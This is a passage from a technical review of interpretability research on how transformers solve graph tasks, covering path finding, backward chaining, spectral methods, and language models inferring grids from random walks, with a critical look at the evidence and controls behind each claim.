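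However, the share of maximal merges was clearly below 100%. The researchers argue that training gave the network no reason to merge maximally, because the training lookaheads did not line up with powers of 2 and the network had more layers than it needed. They use this to explain why the network trained on lookaheads up to 12 did not generalize fully. If every merge had been maximal, six layers would have been enough for lookaheads up to 20.

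"Path merging" thus refers to a family of computations. The network that stopped at a lookahead of 14 belongs to that family by the researchers' test, but it does not run the version in the table. Someone who knew only that the method had found path merging on nearly every input would have wrongly predicted that the network would succeed at a lookahead of 15.

The study is also known for doubting that scale would help. With eight layers, the chance that a training run succeeded fell to almost zero as the graphs grew. On graphs of 31 nodes, larger networks did not reliably need less training to find the solution. Letting the network write out a depth-first search made the task easier, but larger graphs were still difficult. Saparov and colleagues concluded that standard training would not teach future transformers to search, though they acknowledge that much larger networks or other training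 methods might succeed. Their evidence comes from small 2024 transformers trained from scratch on this one task, so it does not support a conclusion about language models in 2026.

Newer theory also gives reason for caution about that conclusion. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) prove that a two-layer transformer can learn depth-first search on directed graphs from suitably chosen data and generalize to unseen graphs. The proof assumes an idealized form of gradient descent and training data that treat all node labels alike, so it does not show that ordinary training will succeed. They also construct transformers with k layers, for k of at least 3, that look ahead 1 + 2^(k−3) steps while searching. With six layers, that is 9 steps, fewer than the 20 that the trained six-layer network handled. The results do not conflict, because the construction does not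 set an upper limit. Both support the idea that the number of steps a transformer can look ahead can grow exponentially with its number of layers.

### Backward chaining in trees

A year earlier, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) had found a slower algorithm in a similar transformer, which they described in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*. Their network also had six layers with one head each, but it was a decoder, in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. It was trained on 150,000 binary trees with 16 nodes each to write out the path from the root to a chosen leaf. On 15,000 new trees, it got the entire path right 99.7% of the time.

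Take the path r → p → q → g, where r is the root and g is the goal. In the first layer, the network copies the parent in each edge to the position of the child, so the position of g now also contains q. It also copies g to the final position. In the second layer, a head at the final position finds the edge that ends in g and copies its parent, q. In the third layer, another head finds the edge that ends in q and copies p. Since p is a child of the root, the network can now output it. The researchers call these heads "deduction heads". Five layers remain after the first, so the network can climb at most five edges.

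Linear probes supported the first step. A probe at the child's position could barely identify the edge before the first layer (an F1 score of 0.11, where 1 is perfect) but identified it perfectly afterwards. An untrained first layer would have been a stricter comparison, since even random attention mixes some of the parent's token into the child's position.

The main evidence came from causal scrubbing, a stricter form of activation patching. The researchers write down what an activation is supposed to represent, then replace it with one from another input where it should represent the same thing. If the hypothesis is right, the network should do as well as before. The score is

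$$L_{\text{CS}} = \frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}}$$

where the three losses belong to the scrubbed network, a network that guesses uniformly and the original network. A score of 1 means that the replacement did no harm.

Brinkmann and colleagues predicted that the head in layer ℓ writes the node ℓ − 1 edges above the goal. To test this, they replaced the head's output with its output from another tree that had the same node in that position. For paths of up to five edges, the network kept close to 100% of its performance. This result also counts against rapid merging in those heads, because if the third layer's head had carried information about the nodes three and four edges above the goal, the replacement would have brought in the wrong nodes.

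On longer paths, the network also starts backward chains at positions that hold no useful information of their own, such as commas, and later joins these partial paths to the main one. The researchers tested this by replacing the activations at those positions after the fourth layer. The replacement had no effect on paths of up to four edges, little effect at five and a large effect beyond that. Even then, the network's predictions did not depend entirely on the partial paths.

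The remaining accuracy comes partly from a heuristic in the last two layers, which raises the score of the current node's children unless they are leaves. Long paths in these trees have few side branches, so this heuristic is often right. The network therefore uses an exact method, backward chaining, on short paths and a mixture of methods on long ones. A researcher who tested only short paths would have found only backward chaining.

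The analysis has limits that affect the comparison with path merging. The network learned from shuffled edge lists, but the analysis covers only lists that begin with the edges nearest the leaves. Each node also has separate tokens for its roles as parent and child, which makes it easier for a head to look up edges in one direction.

### A spectral algorithm in two layers

In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer decoders to write out shortest paths in undirected graphs of three to ten nodes. The decoders were 99.42% accurate on graphs that had not appeared in training. The paper reports no evidence that they use dynamic programming methods such as Bellman-Ford, and proposes an algorithm based on distances between edges.

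The algorithm, Spectral Line Navigation (SLN), uses the line graph, which has a node for every edge of the original graph and joins two nodes if their edges share an endpoint. SLN takes each edge's coordinates from the eigenvectors of the line graph's normalized Laplacian, a matrix that describes which nodes are connected. Edges that are close in the graph tend to have similar coordinates. At each step, SLN follows the edge at the current node whose coordinates are closest to those of any edge at the target.

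The four-node graph from the earlier sections, without its weights, shows how this works. Every two of its edges meet except s–a and b–c. The first useful eigenvector gives these coordinates:

| Edge | Coordinate |
|---|---|
| s–a | 0.71 |
| s–b | 0 |
| a–b | 0 |
| b–c | −0.71 |

To go from s to c, SLN compares the edges s–a and s–b with b–c. Their distances from b–c are 1.41 and 0.71, so it chooses s–b and moves to b. The edge b–c is at distance 0 from itself, so SLN then moves to c. The path s, b, c is the shortest when all edges have equal weight.

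Two observations led to this proposal. Cohen and colleagues inspected attention maps and found some second-layer heads that attend to the edges at the current node and others that attend to the edges at the target. They also compared the distances between edge vectors after the first layer with the distances between spectral coordinates. The best cosine similarity was between 0.907 and 0.928 for the networks with one, two and four heads, and 0.826 for the network with eight.

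These numbers are weaker evidence than they appear. The researchers tried up to 20 eigenvectors and up to 20 principal components of the network's vectors, and reported the best combination. Any other sensible measure of distance between edges would probably correlate with the spectral one, especially on graphs with at most ten nodes, so a network that stored the number of steps between edges might also score highly. The study reports no patching, so it does not show that the network uses these distances to choose its next node.

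SLN found the shortest path in 99.32% of test cases, almost the same as the network. But breadth-first search would get 100%, so the similar accuracy does not show that the network runs SLN. One eigenvector was enough for about 80% of the graphs, and the researchers used more for the others, apparently as many as each graph needed. This gave SLN an advantage, because a network can't adjust its method after seeing whether its answer was right.

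Cohen and colleagues made one prediction that could have failed: networks with fewer than 45 dimensions would not learn the task, because the line graph's matrix has a row for every edge and a ten-node graph has up to 45 edges. A network with 32 dimensions did fail, while those with 64 or more succeeded. The 32-dimensional network learned the task when the graphs were limited to 15 or 25 edges, but not 35. These results fit SLN, but also any other method that needs a separate direction for each edge. They are also somewhat at odds with the finding that a single eigenvector is usually enough.

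### Edge merging and remembered edges

In circuit tracing, researchers first train a transcoder for each MLP, a replacement that reproduces the MLP's output with only a few active features at a time. They then calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output, and draw these contributions as a graph.

*Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing* (Dai, Lo and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to five-layer decoders. In one example, the correct path is 4 → 5 → 7 and the network is about to output 5. The trace shows that the network merges the edges 4–5 and 5–7. To measure this over many inputs, the researchers calculated the share of traced tokens that are evidence for the answer, such as the edges on the path. The network merged edges mostly in the first two layers on sparser graphs and mostly in the third layer on denser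 ones.

This score doesn't identify an algorithm. Path merging, backward chaining and breadth-first search all need the edges on the path, so a correct trace of any of them would score well.

The same study found that the networks had memorized the larger graph from which all their small training graphs were drawn, which the other methods might have missed. When the larger graph had ten nodes, the networks could soon find paths in it without seeing any edge list. When it had 50, their answers more often consisted of edges in the larger graph than of edges in the graph they had been given. Some of their accuracy therefore came from memory. The random ids in the balanced distribution prevent this, because an edge between two ids in one graph doesn't help predict the edges in the next.

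Dai, Long and colleagues (2025), in *GraphGhost*, repeated the path experiment as a toy example before turning to language models. Their five-layer decoder reached 98% accuracy on directed graphs with ten nodes. In the trace, node 4 merged with node 5 at the third layer, and the final position then received the information that an edge connects them. The researchers conclude that this differs from how humans reason, which is by explicitly checking connections and assembling the shortest path.

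The example cannot support that conclusion. *GraphGhost* kept only graphs with a path length of 3, apparently counted in nodes, since the path shown is again 4 → 5 → 7. For such a path, the network only needs to find a node that follows the start and precedes the goal. Every algorithm in this section would combine the same two edges, and so would a person. *GraphGhost* also warns that tracing can miss connections or add false ones, and that readers may mistake its graphs for definitive explanations.

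### Rings without a ring detector

*Discovering Mechanisms in Tokenized Graph Transformers* (Shin, Jeong and Han, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, studies a T5 encoder that receives a graph as a sequence of node and edge tokens. The paper uses activation patching and linear probes on three tasks: counting a node's neighbours, deciding whether a node belongs to a ring, and predicting shortest-path distances. In all three, the early layers compute local properties that resemble neighbour counts.

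For rings, Shin and colleagues found that the network collects evidence that nodes are not in a ring, rather than following edges until they return to the starting node. Such evidence can be easy to find. For example, a node cannot be in a ring if it has only one neighbour, or if all but one of its neighbours are dead ends. A researcher who probed only for cycles could have read the answer from the vectors and wrongly inferred that the network had a cycle detector.

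For distances, the patching results suggest that early layers compute local structure, a single head copies information about which nodes are adjacent, and later layers refine a quantity that resembles distance. A different abstract for the same paper says that what this head does resembles selecting a breadth-first search tree. The conference version calls it an adjacency-copy head, which is closer to what patching can establish, because a head that copies information about neighbours could be part of breadth-first search, Bellman-Ford or several other methods.

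### Different networks or different methods

The table sets the reported algorithms beside the graphs, networks and evidence behind them.

| Reported algorithm | Graphs | Network | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path merging | Directed, without cycles, up to 41 nodes | Six layers, no causal mask | Perturbed attention and patching |
| Backward chaining, with additional chains and a heuristic | Binary trees, 16 nodes | Six-layer decoder | Causal scrubbing, patching and probes |
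| Spectral Line Navigation | Undirected, up to 10 nodes | Two-layer decoder | Attention maps and correlations |
| Edge merging and memory | Small graphs, some drawn from one larger graph | Five-layer decoder | Circuit tracing |
| Neighbour counts, then copied adjacency | Graphs as node and edge tokens | T5 encoder | Patching and probes |

Some of the differences probably come from the networks themselves. In a tree, every node except the root has exactly one parent, so a search that starts at the goal has only one route to follow. A network can climb one edge per layer and store only one chain. In a general directed graph, a node can have several parents, so the network has to track sets of nodes. The balanced distribution also required lookaheads of up to 20, which a six-layer network cannot cover at one edge per layer. The trees had only 16 nodes, and the network could handle the longer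 paths with extra chains and guesses.

Depth also limits which algorithms a model can use. A two-layer decoder that used its first layer to combine edge tokens could climb only one edge with deduction heads, so Cohen and colleagues could hardly have found the algorithm of Brinkmann and colleagues. Exact alternatives to the spectral method are still possible. In the simplified transformers of Ye and colleagues, two layers could in principle handle any ten-node graph, although those networks received an adjacency matrix rather than an edge list.

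The methods also differ in what they can find. Comparing distances between vectors can reveal a geometric pattern but not the order of operations. Circuit tracing shows which tokens contributed, and its results naturally look like merging. Causal scrubbing tests only the hypothesis a researcher has written down. None of these studies applied its method to another group's network, so nobody can yet say how much of the disagreement comes from the tools.

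The two six-layer networks would be the best place to start, since both have one head per layer. Researchers could run the five-step reconstruction on the tree network and causal scrubbing on the path-merging network. If these tests supported the original description of each network, the descriptions would differ because of the networks rather than the methods used to study them.

### How a hypothesis shapes the result

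*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of explaining a network. In the "where-then-what" approach, researchers first find a circuit and then interpret it. In "what-then-where", they start with a candidate algorithm and look for a part of the network that matches it. The second approach can only find algorithms that somebody has thought of, and both can give several answers.

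Méloux and colleagues trained networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute this by checking that at least one input is true and that not both are, or by checking each of the two acceptable cases separately. The researchers tested two candidate algorithms by changing an intermediate value in the algorithm and the matching activations in the network, then comparing the outputs. Each algorithm matched the network perfectly in several places. Many circuits also reproduced the network's answers without error, and single circuits had several valid interpretations.

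A path-finding transformer has far more places where a hypothesized algorithm could fit. Saparov and colleagues point out that their reconstruction does not require a known algorithm. This is true of its five steps, but the evaluation that follows does require one, because it keeps only attention operations that merge paths or copy from nodes reachable from the start or the goal. It therefore tests whether path merging is present, but not whether a different account would fit as well. The researchers accept that the networks may also use other algorithms or heuristics on some inputs.

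The definition of path merging is also broad enough to include backward chaining. A network that climbs one edge per layer adds a very small set to its own at each step, which would count as a series of non-maximal merges. Backward chaining could therefore pass the test for path merging at short lookaheads, but not at a lookahead of 15, because six layers are too few. This makes inputs with long lookaheads much stronger evidence for path merging than those with short ones, even if the share of explained inputs is the same for both.

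Cohen and colleagues were more open about how they chose their hypothesis. They looked to graph theory for a way to embed edges, and called spectral coordinates "the most obvious guess". The guess fitted well, but they did not report how well ordinary distances between edges would have fitted.

### Controls that can rule out an explanation

An untrained network is the easiest control to run. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience study in which standard analysis of a brain scan appeared to show a dead salmon responding to social emotions. It collects similar failures from AI research, including a probe that predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from a language model with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found the same problem with sparse autoencoders,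 which break activations into interpretable features. One explanation is that a random network preserves much of the structure in its input. When a random transformer reads an edge list, its activations still contain the edges, so finding them there does not show that the network has computed anything.

Saparov and colleagues make the best use of the random-network control among the path-finding studies, because their method could have found merges in the random network but did not. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* nevertheless calls this control a low bar. A random network cannot solve the task, so the control doesn't test whether the method confuses one successful algorithm with another. The paper suggests additional comparisons, such as partly trained networks or networks in which only one block has random weights. For path finding, a network trained on ordinary random graphs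 would be useful, since it has learned to search only a few steps ahead.

To tell two working algorithms apart, researchers need an experiment whose result depends on which one the network uses. On the chain s → a → b → c → t, a network that chains backward from t has reached b after three layers, while one that merges maximally has reached s. Replacing the third-layer activation with one from a graph that shares t, c and b but has different nodes above them should have no effect on the first network and change the computation in the second. The experiment needs a longer chain if later layers can undo the change, and it should patch every position that might hold a copy of the replaced information. Otherwise a second route to the answer could hide the effect. In the tree network, for example, the partial paths stored at commas might provide such a route.

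Researchers can also test a proposed algorithm without patching, by writing it as an ordinary program, fixing its settings in advance and looking for new graphs on which it fails. If SLN with a fixed number of eigenvectors takes a wrong turn on some graph and the network takes the same one, this is much better evidence that the network uses SLN than their nearly equal accuracy. If the network is right on most of these graphs, it must be doing something else. The lookahead tests already checked path merging in this way, and they ruled out the maximal version for the network that stopped at 14.

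Researchers could check the methods on hand-built transformers. One researcher could write the weights of a six-layer transformer that chains backward and another that merges paths, then give both to a colleague without saying which is which. If the colleague's method labeled both "path merging", the same label on a trained network would show only that information about the path reached the final position.

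## Language models that infer a graph from random walks

Researchers trained the path-finding transformers for that one task and gave them each graph as a list of edges. A pretrained language model can also infer a graph from a long sequence of words in its prompt, without a list of edges or any change to its weights. Learning from the prompt alone is called in-context learning. The researchers who study it know the exact graph because they created it, but they disagree about what the model does with it.

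### Sixteen words on a grid

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", on a 4-by-4 grid. A word's neighbours are the words directly beside, above or below it. A random walk starts at one word and keeps moving to a randomly chosen neighbour, which produces a text such as "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera". The researchers gave walks of up to 1,400 words, with no mention of the grid, to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, and recorded its next-word predictions.

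They scored the predictions by rule-following accuracy, the total probability that the model gives to valid next words:

$$\text{acc}_t = \sum_{w \in N(w_t)} p(w \mid w_1, \dots, w_t)$$

Here w_t is the current word and N(w_t) is the set of its neighbours. If the neighbours of "apple" are "bird" and "house", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, the accuracy at that point is 0.8. A model that spread its probability evenly over the 16 words would average about 0.20. Llama reaches about 0.90 after roughly 1,000 words.

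Park and colleagues also examined the model's residual stream after layer 26 of 32. They averaged the recent vectors for each word, which gave 16 vectors of 4,096 numbers each. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Early in the walk, a plot of the vectors along the first two directions showed no order. After enough words, the 16 points formed a slightly distorted grid, with neighbouring words next to each other. When the researchers arranged words in a ring instead, the points formed a ring.

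To measure the change, they used Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between the vectors of neighbouring words:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\, \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and h_i is the average vector of word i. If four words in a row are represented by the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, each of the three edges contributes 1. The sum counts every edge in both directions, so the energy is 6. Swapping the numbers of the two middle words raises the energy to 18. But halving all four numbers lowers it to 1.5, and making them all equal lowers it to 0. Park and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement with standardized vectors, which rules out both effects, and got similar but noisier results.

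The energy reached its minimum shortly before the accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues concluded that the model reorganizes its representations to match the graph, which allows it to predict valid next words. They suggested that the model implicitly minimizes the energy. In support, they proved that if a set of vectors has the lowest possible energy without collapsing, its first two principal components are the graph's spectral coordinates, the same kind that Cohen and colleagues proposed for path finding. On the grid, the measured components had cosine similarities of 0.950 and 0.954 with the spectral ones.

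One simpler explanation is that the model copies a neighbour from earlier in the text. The researchers assumed that such a model would always predict a valid neighbour for a word that had already appeared once, or twice in a second version. With a graph of 16 words, the first version would be right 99.8% of the time after 100 words. Llama learns far more slowly, which rules out perfect copying but not a copying mechanism that becomes more reliable each time a pair of words recurs.

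### Copying with induction circuits

Transformers can copy using an induction circuit, which consists of two kinds of attention head. A previous-token head adds information about the preceding word to each position. An induction head then finds earlier positions whose preceding word matches the current one and copies the word there. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the text, the circuit predicts "bird" the next time "apple" appears. Consecutive words in a random walk are always neighbours, so every copied word is a valid next step.

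Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, proposed that Llama uses these circuits to solve the grid task. To find the relevant attention heads, Arditi gave the model 32 random tokens followed by the same 32 again, and ranked all 1,024 heads by how strongly they attended to the preceding token or to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence. Arditi then set the output of the highest-ranked heads to zero and ran the grid task again.

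| Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 |

Removing the top 32 induction heads lowered the accuracy to 0.40 but left the grid clearly visible in the activations. Such a grid is therefore not enough for good predictions. Removing the top 32 previous-token heads made the grid disappear as well.

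These results show that the heads matter, but not that copying is all they do. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found that removing induction heads also made language models worse at learning tasks from examples, so the same heads support a wide range of behaviour. The abstract in the ICLR 2026 programme states that induction circuits can "fully" explain the model's performance, which is a stronger claim than the ablations support. With the top 32 induction heads removed, accuracy was still about twice chance and kept rising as the text grew longer. The remaining, weaker induction heads could account for this, but so could another mechanism.

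### How mixing neighbours produces a grid

Arditi also explained where the grid might come from. A previous-token head adds information about the preceding word, and in a random walk that word is always a neighbour. Averaged over many occurrences, the vector for "apple" therefore contains "apple" plus a mixture of its neighbours. Arditi imitated this with 16 random vectors e_i and a single mixing step:

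$$\tilde{e}_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|} \sum_{j \in N(i)} e_j$$

PCA of the original vectors showed a shapeless cloud. PCA of the mixed vectors showed a clear grid.

A short calculation shows why. Random vectors with 4,096 components are nearly perpendicular and have nearly the same length. If that length is 1, the squared distance between any two of them is 2. A word in the corner has two neighbours, so its new vector contains itself plus half of each. A word next to the corner has three neighbours and gets a third of each. The two new vectors have squared lengths of 1.5 and 1.33, and they overlap by 1/3 + 1/2 = 5/6. The squared distance between them is then 1.5 + 1.33 − 2 · 5/6 = 1.17. The same calculation for other words gives:

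| Distance from the corner to | Before mixing | After mixing |
|---|---|---|
| A direct neighbour | 2 | 1.17 |
| The diagonal neighbour | 2 | 2.25 |
| The word two steps along the edge | 2 | 2.50 |
| The opposite corner | 2 | 3.00 |

PCA recovers the whole grid even though only words within two steps of each other overlap. It can do this because mixing strengthens gradual patterns and weakens abrupt ones. Suppose the words have values of −3, −1, 1 and 3 from the left column to the right. Each word's neighbours have similar values to its own, so adding their average multiplies the value by between 1.67 and 2. If the values instead alternate between 1 and −1 like the squares of a chessboard, adding the neighbours' average cancels each word's value. The strongest remaining patterns run from left to right and from top to bottom, and together they give each word's position in the grid.

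Mixing also explains why the principal components closely match the spectral coordinates, which are the most gradual patterns on a graph. Any process that averages over neighbours should produce this match, whether or not the model minimizes an energy. The timing is also weak evidence for the original claim, because previous-token heads form the first half of the induction circuit and their effect on the vectors should appear before the circuit predicts well.

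Arditi also found signs of mixing in individual activations. When "math" followed "plane", its vectors tended to lie between the averages for "plane" and "math", and when it followed "egg", they tended to lie between the averages for "egg" and "math". If each word simply moved to its place on a map, we would not expect its vectors to depend on the preceding word in this way.

The formula is much simpler than the model. A real attention head transforms what it copies and can pass on only part of it, and Llama has many heads and layers that then process the result. Arditi also tested only the 4-by-4 grid and acknowledges that the formula does not explain why the grid appears so late. Previous-token heads are active from the start of the text, so the grid should appear much earlier if mixing were the only cause.

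*Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (Yang, Tanaka and Hu, 2025) presents a theory that may help explain the delay. Two of the three authors also worked on the original study. In their model, each layer averages over earlier words related to the current one, so later layers smooth the vectors further. At position k, a vector differs from its eventual value by at most a constant divided by √k, so the bound halves each time the text quadruples in length. However, the theory takes the attention patterns as given. In tests on real models, its assumptions about attention accounted for a little over 70% of the connections.

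### Changing the grid inside the model

Arditi's ablations removed whole heads, so they could not show what would happen if only the grid were missing. Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, ran that experiment on the same model. Ransome collected the first two principal components from ten walks with the same word placement, combined them into three directions, and removed those directions from the residual stream. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%. Removing three random directions had no effect, but this is a weak control because three random directions out of 4,096 contain almost none of the variation between words. Three directions with as much variation as the grid would have been a fairer comparison.

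Ransome then combined this with Arditi's ablation. Accuracy was 28% without the top 32 previous-token heads and 20% when the three directions were also removed, the chance level for a walk that visits well-connected words more often. Ransome concluded that the geometry is a significant part of how these heads contribute to the predictions, rather than a side effect.

Park and colleagues had already found something similar. They changed the first two components of the current word's vector to match those of another word, and checked whether the model's top prediction was now a neighbour of that other word. On the grid, this happened in 57% of cases, compared with 17% without the change. Changing three components raised this to 68%. They described the causal link as strong but incomplete.

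Both experiments show that the model uses information in these directions, so the grid is not a mere by-product. But neither shows that the model uses the grid as a map. An induction head uses information added by previous-token heads to find positions preceded by the current word. If part of that information lies in the three directions, removing them will disrupt copying. Changing a word's components could also make the induction head search for a different word. The copying circuit could therefore use this information at each position, and the same information could produce a grid when a researcher averages it.

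Ransome's other measurements fit this explanation. The grid lay in nearly the same directions on every walk when the same words stayed in the same places, but the directions were barely related when those words moved to different places. Mixing predicts this change because each moved word's vector contains different neighbours.

### Two graphs in one text

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence that Llama does more than copy. They built texts from 100-word segments, each a walk on either a 4-by-4 grid or a ring of 16 words, and varied the share of segments from each graph. They argue that a model that infers structure should need more evidence for the grid, which has 24 edges, than for the ring, which has 16, and that a model that copies should treat both alike. They fitted a curve to Llama's accuracy and found that Llama needed more text for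 the grid than for the ring, and still more as the share of ring segments increased.

A copying model could behave the same way. Each edge can be crossed in two directions, so the grid has 48 possible transitions and the ring has 32. In 1,000 steps, a walk makes each transition about 21 times on the grid and 31 times on the ring. If copying becomes more reliable with repetition, the model will learn the ring faster. A larger share of ring segments also leaves fewer grid transitions to copy.

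Kowalyshyn and colleagues base their main argument on an experiment in which both graphs used the same 16 words in equal shares. They report that PCA showed the grid and the ring in perpendicular sets of directions, and argue that a copying circuit would instead produce a single blend of the two.

But a single blend can also contain two separate pictures. For example, 16 words numbered 0 to 15 can be placed on two rings. The first ring joins each word to the next number, the second joins it to the number three further on, and both wrap around after 15. Each word has four neighbours, and Arditi's formula adds a quarter of each. The patterns that show the first ring as a circle grow by a factor of 1.65, and those that show the second grow by a factor of 1.27. The only other pattern that grows is the constant one, which PCA removes. The first two principal components therefore show the first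 ring and the next two show the second, although the only operation was local averaging. Principal components are perpendicular by definition, so finding the two graphs in perpendicular directions is not additional evidence.

The published evidence for the separation is also limited. According to its caption, the main figure shows the same plots with the edges of either the grid or the ring drawn on top. Kowalyshyn and colleagues leave for future work the measurement of how the directions align with each graph.

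The energy measurements also don't support the paper's claim that the geometry improved along with the predictions. The paper divides the Dirichlet energy by the overall spread of the vectors, so a lower value means that neighbours are closer together relative to other words. For the ring, the reported value rose from 0.785 in short texts to 0.828 after 1,400 words, which means the alignment became slightly worse. The difference is smaller than the reported uncertainty of 0.076, so the energy probably did not change meaningfully. On a 16-word ring, unrelated random vectors would score about 1.07, and one round of Arditi's mixing would reduce this to 0.40. Both measured values lie between these, which would fit a weaker form of mixing that was present from early on.

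### Patching and steering between graphs

Kowalyshyn and colleagues also intervened on the model with activation patching. They used 200 pairs of texts, each with one text from the grid and one from the ring, both ending in the same word. They copied the activation at the final position from one run into the other and measured how far the model's preference moved towards the word's neighbours in the graph the activation came from. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means a complete switch, the effect was 0.598 at layer 16, 0.860 at layer 26 and 0.987 at layer 30.

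The near-complete switch at layer 30 is unsurprising. Llama has only 32 layers, and it makes its prediction from this position, so the patch transfers an almost finished answer.

In the late layers, the patch also made the model favour edges that had not appeared in the text receiving the patch. Copying could still explain this, because the activation came from a 1,400-word walk on the other graph. If that graph is the grid, each transition appears about 29 times in the walk. The source run could have copied its prediction from those occurrences, and the patch would then have carried it over.

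In the steering experiment, the vector was the average activation in grid texts minus the average in ring texts. Adding it to the model's activations on new ring texts, at five times its original length, recovered 0.449 of the difference between the two graphs. A random vector of the same length recovered 0.019, and a vector computed from shuffled labels recovered −0.006. This is the best evidence in the study, because a single vector averaged over many texts can't contain the particular transition the model needs to copy next.

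Even so, it may contain something simpler than a graph. A walk on the grid visits the four central words twice as often as the corners, while a walk on the ring visits all words equally often. Central words also have more neighbours on the grid. A vector that made the model more likely to predict central words would therefore shift the score in the right direction without representing any edges, and neither control rules this out. Kowalyshyn and colleagues found that individual unseen edges were much harder to steer. They conclude that copying and inference of structure work side by side, which remains possible, but their experiments do not yet separate the two.

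### Using the graph for a different task

If the model has a map of the graph, it should be able to use it for more than predicting the next step of the walk. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three Gemma 3 models from Google and on OLMo-2-13B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

Their first test changed only where the walk appeared. The models reliably continued the walk with a valid word when it was part of their own reply. When it was in the user's message, they had to begin a new reply before naming the next word, and their accuracy dropped sharply. The words' vectors matched the graph equally well in both cases. Induction circuits are a natural explanation for the drop. With the walk in the user's message, the last token before the answer is a formatting marker rather than a word from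 the walk, so the circuit has no suitable earlier match.

Their second test followed the walk with examples of a rule, such as moving two steps down the grid, and asked the models to apply it to a new word. The models could not solve this by copying the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the same word. Accuracy on the 4-by-4 grid was about 40%. When the prompt gave each word's coordinates, some models scored above 75%, so they could learn the rule but had trouble applying it to a graph they had to infer. Lepori and colleagues call such representations inert, meaning present but unused for the task. The same possibility makes successful probes harder to interpret.

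Even 40% may overstate the models' ability. The two-step rule allows only eight pairs on this grid, and they use each of the 16 words once. The prompt gave six pairs and half of a seventh, which left three unused words. A model that guessed among those three would be right a third of the time.

In a September 2026 follow-up, *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, including Park, put up to 32 complete demonstrations before the question. Each had its own walk, a new placement of words and solved examples of the two-step rule. The demonstrations raised accuracy on all nine models tested, six open and three closed. In the open models, neither a linear probe for the graph nor the Dirichlet energy improved, so these models had not formed a clearer representation of the graph.

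Matsutani and colleagues attribute part of the gain to greater use of the existing representation. To test this, they trained probes for the graph, removed the directions the probes used, and compared the damage with that from removing random directions. In all 15 combinations of model and graph, removing the graph directions did more damage, relative to removing random ones, when the prompt contained 16 demonstrations than when it contained none. The difference was statistically significant in 12 of the 15.

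Much of the reported increase comes from the control, in which random directions were removed. For the smallest model on the 4-by-4 grid, demonstrations reduced the damage from removing random directions from 0.221 to 0.052, but reduced the damage from removing the graph directions only from 0.117 to 0.106. Across the 15 combinations, demonstrations always reduced the damage from random removal, but increased the damage from graph removal in only eight. Demonstrations may simply have made the predictions more robust to disruption in general, though less so when the graph directions are removed.

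Elimination also explains much of the improvement, as Matsutani and colleagues acknowledge. With more demonstrations, the models more often chose one of the three remaining words. Qwen3 models did almost as well when the walk in the question was shuffled, which destroys most of the information about the graph. But the models also chose correctly among the three more often than chance, so elimination isn't the whole explanation.

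Stronger models depend much more on the walk. With 32 demonstrations and no written reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% accuracy, and shuffling the walk clearly lowered its score. Earlier in the year, Lepori and colleagues had found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 failed on grids even with written reasoning, but their tests used much longer walks and no such demonstrations. The difficulty is therefore not a fixed limit of language models. GPT-6.1-Terra is closed, so researchers cannot inspect its activations and nobody knows whether it uses a grid like the one in Llama.

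### Why knowing the graph did not settle the dispute

Everyone in this dispute knew the true graph, and PCA recovered it almost perfectly, which would usually count as a success when testing a tool. But the known graph is ground truth only about the task, and PCA would produce the same picture whether the model had a map or was copying. The experiments that changed people's views removed or altered something inside the model, and even those left several explanations open.

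A transformer with hand-set weights would give a better test of the tool. It would need only a previous-token head and an induction head, so researchers would know that it only copies. If PCA showed a grid in this transformer too, as Arditi's formula suggests it would, then a grid in Llama could not count as evidence of a map. Researchers could also use the transformer to check the other methods, including Ransome's removal of directions and the steering vector.

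Researchers could test Llama with a walk that never crosses one particular edge of the grid. A copying circuit would have no example of that transition to copy. A model that had inferred the grid could still infer the missing edge. At one end of that edge, it would then give the word at the other end more probability than other words that are also three steps away by the remaining routes.

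## Language models that answer graph questions written as text

The random-walk prompts never mention the graph. Most tests of graph reasoning in language models instead describe the whole graph and then ask a question, for example whether two nodes are connected, how long the shortest path between them is, or whether the graph contains a cycle. The four-node graph from the earlier sections could appear in either of these wordings:

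| Wording | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Edge list | "The edges and their weights are (0, 1, 2), (0, 2, 5), (1, 2, 1), (2, 3, 3). How long is the shortest path from 0 to 3?" |
| Story | "The road from Ash to Birch takes 2 minutes, Ash to Cedar 5, Birch to Cedar 1 and Cedar to Dale 3. How long is the fastest trip from Ash to Dale?" |

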